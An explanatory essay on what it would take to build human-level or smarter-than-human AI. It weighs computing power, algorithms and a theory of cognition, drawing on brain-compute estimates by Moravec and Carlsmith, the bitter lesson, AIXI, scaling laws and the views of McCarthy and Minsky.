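# What it would take to build AI smarter than people: understanding, compute and algorithms

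## The three conditions and what it means to need them

Human-level AI can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Superhuman AI, or smarter-than-human AI, outperforms the best human experts across nearly all of that work. Researchers have argued for decades about what building either would require. The main candidates are a scientific understanding of how thinking works, enough computing power, and good enough algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run a system. The answer matters for forecasting because analysts can chart computing power year by year, but nobody knows how to measure how far researchers are from understanding how thinking works.

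"Human-level" is a vague term. The more common label is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) observes is often used as shorthand for various kinds of very capable system. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and gives AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people. By that standard, the systems of late 2025 had a narrower range of abilities than such an adult but were far ahead on some specific tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and each person is more competent at some things than others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

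These objections make it hard to say exactly when AI crosses the line. They matter less for a rough forecast, because a system that did nearly all intellectual work well would surpass anyone it could reasonably be compared with. The line also matters less in practice because, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki points out, AI can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough abilities, even if it doesn't match them in all.

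### Necessary on one route

A result cannot happen without its necessary conditions, and a sufficient condition guarantees the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. They are not sufficient, since a planet could have both but no people.

Most results can be reached in more than one way, and arguments about "what AI requires" tend to go wrong by overlooking this. *Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), describes a house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing inflammable nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right spot. But the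 short-circuit, the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient, and the short-circuit was an indispensable part of that set. It would be irrelevant to a different sufficient set that included the stove. Only a factor that appears in every sufficient set, as oxygen does, is necessary without qualification.

Suppose that one route to human-level AI combines an enormous computer with a fairly simple learning method, and another combines a modest computer with a deep theory of thought. Only someone without the enormous computer would need the theory. So a person who says that AI requires an understanding of cognition might mean that every route requires it, or that the only practical route does. The claim about every route is much stronger and is hard to establish, because it has to rule out routes nobody has tried. A single success without the theory would refute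 it. Every route does require computing power, since a program has to run on something, so the disagreement there is about how much.

### How developers make a current model

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. A training run of 10^23 FLOP would take a single processor running at 10^15 FLOP per second about three years, or a thousand such processors a little over a day.

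Developers use compute to train a model once, then use more every time somebody runs the finished model. Each use takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, so a developer with enough hardware to train a system can usually run a great many copies of it.

Training begins with pretraining. Developers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and feed it a vast amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program checks which token came next and adjusts the numbers so that the network would have given that token a slightly higher probability. It repeats this step an enormous number of times.

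Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, follows pretraining. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program strengthens the tendencies that led to good scores. Developers use this stage to teach a model to reason at length and to act. Roughly speaking, according to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows.

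Pretraining has a standard gauge, the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model "I really like", look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for the other words and average the results. With invented probabilities for two models, and each word counted as one token, the sum looks like this:

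| Next word | Older model: probability | Older model: error | Newer model: probability | Newer model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average (loss) | | 2.76 | | 2.07 |

A lower loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 16 for the older model and 8 for the newer one. A perplexity of 16 means that the older model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely words.

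A model's loss, often reported as perplexity, does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's published figures show little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the effect for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as the group's best scores did (95% interval 35% to 75%). Loss is even harder to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

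### Three things "understanding" can mean

Someone who says nobody understands intelligence and someone who says engineers obviously understand how to build it may both be right, because they mean different things by "understand".

As a candidate condition for AI, "understanding of cognition" means a theory of intelligence, an account of how thinking works that is good enough to guide the design of a system that thinks. With such a theory, a designer could say in advance which parts a mind needs and what a given design could do.

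Understanding can also mean know-how, the practical ability to set up a training process that produces a capable system. Know-how consists of a network design (the architecture), a training procedure and a recipe for the data, so it is the same thing as algorithms.

Or it can mean knowledge of one particular trained system: which mechanisms inside it produce which answers, and why it behaves as it does.

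Current developers know how to build AI, but they lack much of the theory behind it and much of the knowledge of the finished system. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", produced by repeating one straightforward optimisation step many times on a vast amount of compute. He reports that OpenAI's large training runs are in effect experiments, and that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He says the field has no satisfactory account of generalisation, or how a trained system applies what it learned to new situations, and he doubts that one will come soon without help from more powerful AI. Researchers can pick out small mechanisms inside a trained system, much as neuroscientists do with brains, but they cannot describe its behaviour as a whole in terms they can fully understand. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes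 developers as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

OpenAI works on principled algorithms and makes testable predictions, so its know-how isn't blind. But a developer can deliberately lower the loss without knowing which abilities will appear when it falls. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Plant breeders before genetics could similarly raise better wheat reliably without being able to say what they were changing.

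Pachocki is describing systems his own company builds, so he is a good source on this point. His account shows that people can build highly capable systems without first having a theory of intelligence. Whether the same know-how is enough to build human-level AI is a separate question, and much of the disagreement between forecasters is about it.

### Effective compute

Mackie's conditions are either present or absent, whereas compute and algorithms vary by degree. Better algorithms can make up for less compute, and vice versa, so forecasters want a single quantity that covers both.

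The research group Epoch AI supplies the usual definitions. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, and the size of the saving measures the algorithmic progress. If an old method would need ten times the compute to match a new one, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. Effective compute then follows:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

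Efficiency here is measured relative to a baseline method, whose efficiency is set at 1. Suppose one developer trains a model on 10^26 FLOP with the baseline method, and a rival trains one on 10^25 FLOP with a method ten times as efficient. Both have 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, so on this accounting their models should be equally capable. If the rival later triples its hardware and doubles its efficiency, its effective compute grows sixfold.

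Epoch AI warns that "algorithmic" is something of a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from better data. The formula also treats efficiency as one number that holds at every size of training run, but some methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage grows with training compute. The rival's method might multiply efficiency by ten at 10^25 FLOP and only by three at 10^22, in which case a small developer who copied it would gain much less. Finally, the formula can be used to calculate how much more efficient a method would have to be to replace a given amount of hardware, but not whether such a method exists or how long it would take to find.

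Games give examples of the trade between algorithms and compute. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, compares two programs that play the board game Go. MoGo, the stronger program, needed 64 simulations to reach a playing strength that took FatMan 1,024, though each of FatMan's simulations probably used less hardware. In chess, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that a modern program, Stockfish, plays at the same level on a desktop processor from 1994. The trade works less well for chess programs built on neural networks, which lose more playing strength on slow hardware.

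Grace concedes that Go is not much like general intelligence, but uses it to draw a graph that applies more widely. One axis is hardware, the other is software quality, and a curve runs through every combination that yields human-level AI. The human brain is one point on that curve, the combination evolution happened to find, and engineers might reach the curve with far more hardware or far less. The curve's shape determines whether the date of human-level AI depends on compute or algorithms. If a great improvement in software saves only a little hardware, human-level AI will arrive at about the same level of compute whatever methods people use, so the date depends on compute. If small improvements in software save a lot of hardware, it depends on algorithms. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way in 2015.

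### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a state in which existing computers could already run human-level AI, but nobody has found the method. Suppose the world's computers together perform 10^21 FLOP per second, and a human-level system would need 10^23 with the best known methods. If a laboratory then finds a method 10,000 times as efficient, the requirement falls to 10^19, and existing computers could run a hundred copies at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* associates the idea with abrupt change for this reason, since there may be many powerful systems as soon as there is one. If the new method were only a hundred times as efficient, a single copy would take every computer on Earth. AI Impacts also describes this alternative, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap and the first powerful systems stay rare.

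*Taboo “compute overhang”* finds no agreed definition of the term. It also objects to the one given here because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, which makes "sufficient hardware already exists" a nearly empty claim. The objection is fair, but a claim of overhang becomes informative once it specifies a level of algorithms that researchers have some realistic chance of reaching, and how soon.

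### Where the views part

People who agree on all of these terms can still disagree about how much more effective compute human-level AI would need than the largest training runs so far have used. Estimates based on the brain are also uncertain because it is unclear what combination of compute and algorithms the brain uses.

People also disagree about whether more compute would be enough on its own. Developers might be able to build AI smarter than people by keeping roughly the present methods and adding hardware, along with the data, electricity and money that go with it. Or those methods might fall short of human level at any scale a company could afford.

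Another question is whether algorithms improve without more compute. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and says meaningful progress in them tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, the two factors in the identity are not independent, and a freeze on hardware would slow both. Otherwise, a laboratory with clever researchers and a fixed stock of chips could keep making progress for a long time.

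The oldest dispute is over whether getting from current AI to AI smarter than people requires new insight into cognition. Developers have come this far using know-how, without a theory of intelligence. Those who still expect to need one have to say which abilities current methods of growing AI systems cannot produce, and why more compute and better training would not produce them.

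## The view that computing power decides the matter

One view is that compute determines when human-level AI arrives, because researchers will find good enough methods soon after they get big enough computers, and probably not much earlier. If that is right, forecasting the date is fairly simple. Forecasters can estimate how much compute a human-level system needs, then extend the trend in hardware prices to find when that much will be affordable.

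### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, came to this view in the 1970s while trying to make computers see. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he compared his laboratory's PDP-10 computer with the human visual system. He estimated that the visual system handles ten images a second, each with a million points, and applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered this estimate to 100,000 times because a computer does not have to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

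Moravec likened AI research to early aviation. A plane with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but "with enough power anything will fly", and designers learn aerodynamics fastest once they have some bad aeroplanes to study. He expected that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware within ten years, but it didn't. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the computers available to people in his field stayed at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) until around 1990.

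His best-known estimate starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, goes through four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or motion in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes 10 million detections a second.
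2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^7 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. If the rest of the brain computes as much per unit of volume, matching it takes 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the third and fourth steps. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got an estimate of 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold.

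Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the figures agree. I would give this check little weight because the fraction is a guess, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

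Moravec expected cheap machines to reach 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. He specified cheap machines because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do one person's work. Grace doubts this, arguing that somebody would surely build human-level AI for a million dollars if they could, and that the price of the same computing power takes about fifteen years to fall from a million dollars to a thousand.

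The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and predicted human-level AI by 2029. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every year, a hundredfold difference in the estimate changes the forecast by less than seven years.

### Carlsmith's four methods

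Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a much more thorough estimate in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a rate of calculation high enough for any cognitive task the brain can do.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method is based on counting signals between brain cells. Neurons send electrical pulses, or spikes, across connections called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. If modelling the effect of each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He expects that range to also cover learning and the processes that determine whether each neuron fires, and he thinks the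 brain's other kinds of signalling add little.

Moravec used the functional method, which is to find a part of the brain that computers can imitate, then scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, for instance, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The scaling factor could be anything from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether it is based on mass, neurons, synapses or energy. Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, using a program that classifies images, but he had to guess how much of the cortex does comparable work and calls those guesses "very made-up".

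The limit method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer doing ordinary arithmetic on that much power could manage about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. This isn't a strict upper limit for the brain, which need not work by ordinary arithmetic. Finally, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reports two such estimates but did not check them.

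| Method | Basis | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes crossing synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | About 7 × 10^21 at most |
| Communication | Comparison with a graphics chip | 10^14 or less |
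| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and sees less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21.

He cautions that the estimate is not a minimum. Somebody who counts 100,000 bricks in the only bridge they know has learned that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He also notes that the estimate leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, and that it doesn't imply human-level AI is close. In 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could already do up to 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer did 4 × 10^17. Moravec's hardware forecast had held up well, but human-level AI did not yet exist.

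Developers have to train a system before they can run it, and training can take far more compute. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which draws on Carlsmith's work, therefore estimates training compute.

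### Where the program comes from

A computer as powerful as the brain would still need the right program. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, immediately raised this objection. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers could reach that level if somebody programmed them well enough. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

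McCarthy also proposed a test, based on the fact that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, given enough memory and time. By Moravec's own estimate, the PDP-10 could do all the visual processing for one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force solved vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

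This is a strong reply to the view that the programs already existed and only needed faster machines, but it works less well against the view that faster machines help people find programs. At two days a picture, a researcher can run fewer than 200 trials a year. Moravec argued in his 1976 essay that more power would let researchers experimentally compare methods that were then too slow to try. He was also thinking mainly of perception. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he allows that the belief that the hardware was sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning, but calls it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data a second.

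In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked why, if computing power sets the pace, most AI researchers shouldn't be fired and the money spent on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec calculated that if 1,000 researchers used ordinary workstations and computing costs halved every year, each would have human-equivalent hardware in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. So even Moravec thought that AI needed many people trying many things, although he held that computing power was the scarcest input "under current circumstances".

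Moravec believed trial and error would succeed because it had worked before. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, and he estimated that this took at most about 10^18 "survival experiments". That is good evidence that a blind search can find the program, but it doesn't show that engineers would have enough computing power to run one.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Chess, vision and speech had improved along with computers, but many researchers avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems that they thought required more knowledge, which people would have to enter by hand. This objection is much weaker now, because language models have acquired a great deal of knowledge from text without anyone entering it fact by fact.

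Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) drew on neuroscience to argue that the program for a superintelligence might be fairly simple. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one piece of cortex can learn another's job, a few general learning rules may account for most of what the cortex does. Bostrom guessed that neuroscience would supply those rules by about 2012, and he doubted that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of adjustable numbers. His mistake favours the compute view, because an old algorithm went much further than he expected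 once people had the hardware for it.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a general rule from this kind of experience. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing gets cheaper, and in a little more time than a typical project takes, somebody with a simpler method and a bigger machine overtakes them.

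His first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search by using special features of the game, but the programs that succeeded combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

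In the 1970s, some entrants to a US government speech recognition competition built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Those systems lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation, and deep learning later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. Computer vision followed the same pattern. Early programs looked for edges, cylinders or other hand-designed features. Modern networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and they learn the rest.

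Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them. He names two methods, search and learning, that seem to scale without limit. The compute view's main answer to McCarthy is that people don't have to write the program, because a computer can find it.

The history supports a narrower claim than "compute is all that matters". Convolution and self-play are algorithms that people had to invent. The long gap between chess and Go shows that a method which scales well on one problem may need an important addition before it works on the next. All four of Sutton's examples are successes, so they can't show how often a general method fails despite plenty of compute. They also don't indicate how much compute human-level AI would take.

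### AIXI: search with no limit on compute

The extreme version of the idea that a computer can find the program is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and repeats. Its only starting assumption about its environment is that some computer program generates what it observes.

Before each action, AIXI considers every possible program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far. It gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the weight. Then it finds the plan π with the greatest weighted reward and takes that plan's first action:

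best plan = the π that maximises Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(π, q)

The sum runs over all the programs that fit the past, and R(π, q) is the total reward that plan π would earn, up to some fixed future time, if q were the true environment. Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter gets eight times the weight of the longer, or 8/9 of the total. Suppose also that the shorter gives a reward of 1 only for going left, and the longer gives a reward of 5 only for going right. The expected reward is then 8/9 × 1 = 0.89 for left and 1/9 × 5 = 0.56 for right, so AIXI goes left.

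AIXI is defined so that no agent has a higher expected reward when environments have these weights. The definition contains nothing about language, memory, concepts or planning techniques. So if computing power were unlimited, a few lines of mathematics would be enough to specify a very general kind of intelligence, and nobody would need to know how human thinking works. AIXI is itself a theory of intelligence, but it is very short and doesn't help in designing a practical system.

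The result does not show that any actual amount of compute is enough. AIXI is uncomputable because some candidate programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A finite computer can only approximate AIXI. Hutter described a computable version that considers only programs up to ℓ bits long that run for at most t steps, but it needs on the order of t × 2^ℓ steps for each action. For programs of just 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, 2^ℓ is about 10^301, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10^80.

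The guarantee also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly.

Another problem is that AIXI exchanges actions and observations with its environment but does its computation outside it. Real agents run on hardware that is part of the world and much smaller than it. AIXI considers only computable environments, and because AIXI is uncomputable, none of them can contain it. It cannot properly represent the possibility that an anvil might fall on its computer and end its calculations. More compute would not fix this, because the flaw is in AIXI's definition.

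### What ten times more compute buys

AIXI shows that search can replace insight at an absurd price. Whether compute decides the matter in practice depends on the price of methods that people can actually run, and in 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured one. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of data. They found that pretraining loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as compute rose:

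L = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the results. The fitted value of α was about 0.05. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, a much larger model, later that year, its researchers fitted nearly the same curve: L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The first row below shows the formula's result for that amount of compute, and the other rows extend the curve.

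| Training compute | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, which cuts it by about 10.5% wherever a developer starts on the curve. Doubling compute cuts the loss by 3.3%. Halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times as much compute.

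The compute needed is large but predictable. Before paying for a large training run, a developer who knows the curve can work out roughly what loss it will reach. The developer also has to divide the extra compute between a bigger model and more data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into size, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as big on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected that split in favour of more data.

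The curve summarizes experiments, and nobody has derived it from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local, because different ranges of compute can have different slopes. Its general version of the law adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Text must have such a floor, since no reader could predict every word. The simple formula must eventually fail because it has no floor.

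GPT-3 also provides a rough check on the brain estimates. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain would take about ten years to do as much arithmetic as GPT-3's training run, yet GPT-3 was far below human level. Unless the brain does far more arithmetic than Carlsmith estimates, matching that amount was not enough to reach human level with the methods of 2020.

### The scaling hypothesis

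The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2020) argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a lower loss brings more intelligence. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time, though each part will scale once they have it.

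Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and similar in design. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had built in a mechanism for this.

The argument for expecting more of this is that predicting text well requires understanding. Branwen measures error in bits per character of text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7. The remaining improvements are small but require much more understanding. For example, a sentence might say that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always gets such pronouns right beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character.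 Keeping track of who is alive, or knowing what a freezer does to ice cream, reduces the error by even less. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to get these things right too, and Branwen asks on what grounds anyone could then deny that it understands.

Branwen admits to having long found this unconvincing. AIXI also solves AI in theory, and pretraining might have been just as impractical. It might have needed more text than exists, used all the model's capacity to memorise facts, or stopped improving because the architecture was wrong. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because the loss was still falling as expected and new abilities were appearing.

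Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in base-2 logarithms and the second in natural logarithms. With both in natural logarithms, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or 25%. If anything, the correction helps Branwen's argument, since a smaller drop in loss brought the same gain in ability. But it also shows how loosely loss and ability are connected. Branwen, like Yudkowsky later, knew of nobody who could predict which abilities a given drop would bring.

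Critics can accept that scaling lowers a language model's loss and still reject the conclusion that it will produce human-level AI. *larger language models may disappoint you* describes enthusiasts as reasoning that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss, and that somebody will do this because it takes no new concepts. Its author nonetheless suspects that language models will at most become components of a human-level system.

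In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton also criticised language models for learning to imitate what people write rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions. He still thinks that general methods and more compute will work best, but he doubts that predicting human text is the right method to scale.

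## The view that cognition must be understood first

McCarthy told Moravec in 1976 that existing computers were good enough and the ideas were missing. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still held that the machines of the late 1970s would have been fast enough with the right programs. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1977, could do about 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per second, about one six-millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. McCarthy's view therefore implied that a well-designed program could do the brain's work with far less computation than the brain uses.

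John McCarthy thought programs had only the abilities whose mechanisms their designers understood well enough to write down. If a computer needed an enormous amount of calculation to match a person, he took that as proof that its designers did not know how to do the task efficiently. His main example was Deep Blue, which made up for its lack of understanding by examining millions of times as many positions as a human player. He complained that chess programmers were like geneticists who had given up studying fruit flies and started racing them.

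Computer Go later provided a test of this diagnosis. In 2007, when Go programs were still very weak, McCarthy said they lacked a mechanism that people use, which is to divide a position into parts, analyse each part, and then work out how the parts interact. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by combining search with learning, without anyone programming in this mechanism. McCarthy was right that Go needed new ideas as well as faster machines, but those ideas were about how to train and search, and nobody had to work out first how people understand a Go position.

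If human-level AI depends on fundamental ideas that nobody has had yet, as McCarthy believed, nobody can say when it will arrive. In 1987 he would estimate only that it was "between 5 and 500 years" away.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed about the hardware. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) argued that computers were already powerful enough to simulate minds, provided that somebody could describe those minds clearly enough to program them. He disagreed with McCarthy about what the description would look like. He accused psychologists of "physics envy" for hoping to find a few laws of thought like Newton's laws of motion. A brain has hundreds of distinct parts, and he regarded each as a makeshift fix that evolution had added for some problem, often one caused by an earlier part.

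Minsky's own work with robots led him to the same view. His group tried to make a computer recognise objects by finding their edges, but some edges were hidden and others were only decoration. Finding surfaces by their texture and shading also worked only some of the time. The group concluded that a dependable system needed several methods and a way of switching between them. In PBS NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2010 interview, Minsky recommended 20 or 30 methods under a higher-level manager that identifies the kind of problem. He did not think AI would happen "without a good architecture", and he thought his colleagues were wasting their time by each looking for one method that would solve everything.

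### A few principles or many parts

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) argue that many disputes about the future of AI depend on whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does. The alternative is that intelligence is more like a Swiss army knife, a collection of special tools with no simple theory behind it. McCarthy's joke that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects" assumes the first view, because the engineering project comes after the breakthroughs.

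| | If a few principles are enough | If it takes many special parts |
|---|---|---|
| How human-level AI arrives | Through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning | Gradually, as hardware grows and special tricks accumulate |
| What neuroscience contributes | An account of why the brain works, which designers can use before anyone can copy a brain | Particular tricks to copy from the brain |
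| Progress past human level | Possibly sudden, because AI could design much better algorithms | More gradual |
| Safety | People may understand the design well enough to show that it is safe | The design is too complicated for proof or advance control |

Some of their evidence comes from animals. If intelligence rests on a few principles, evolution should be able to make a cleverer animal by adding more of the same brain tissue. If it rests on special tricks, more tissue should not help, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, which favours simple principles. The evidence for special tricks is that people are very good at seeing and navigating, which their ancestors needed to do, and poor at long mental arithmetic, which their ancestors did not.

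Salamon and colleagues also consider the "no free lunch" theorems about learning from limited data. No learning method predicts better than any other on average across all possible worlds. One method beats another only when its guesses suit the world it is in. So a general learning method can exist only if the problems people care about share some regularities it can exploit. The theorems do not establish how many regularities there are or whether they are simple.

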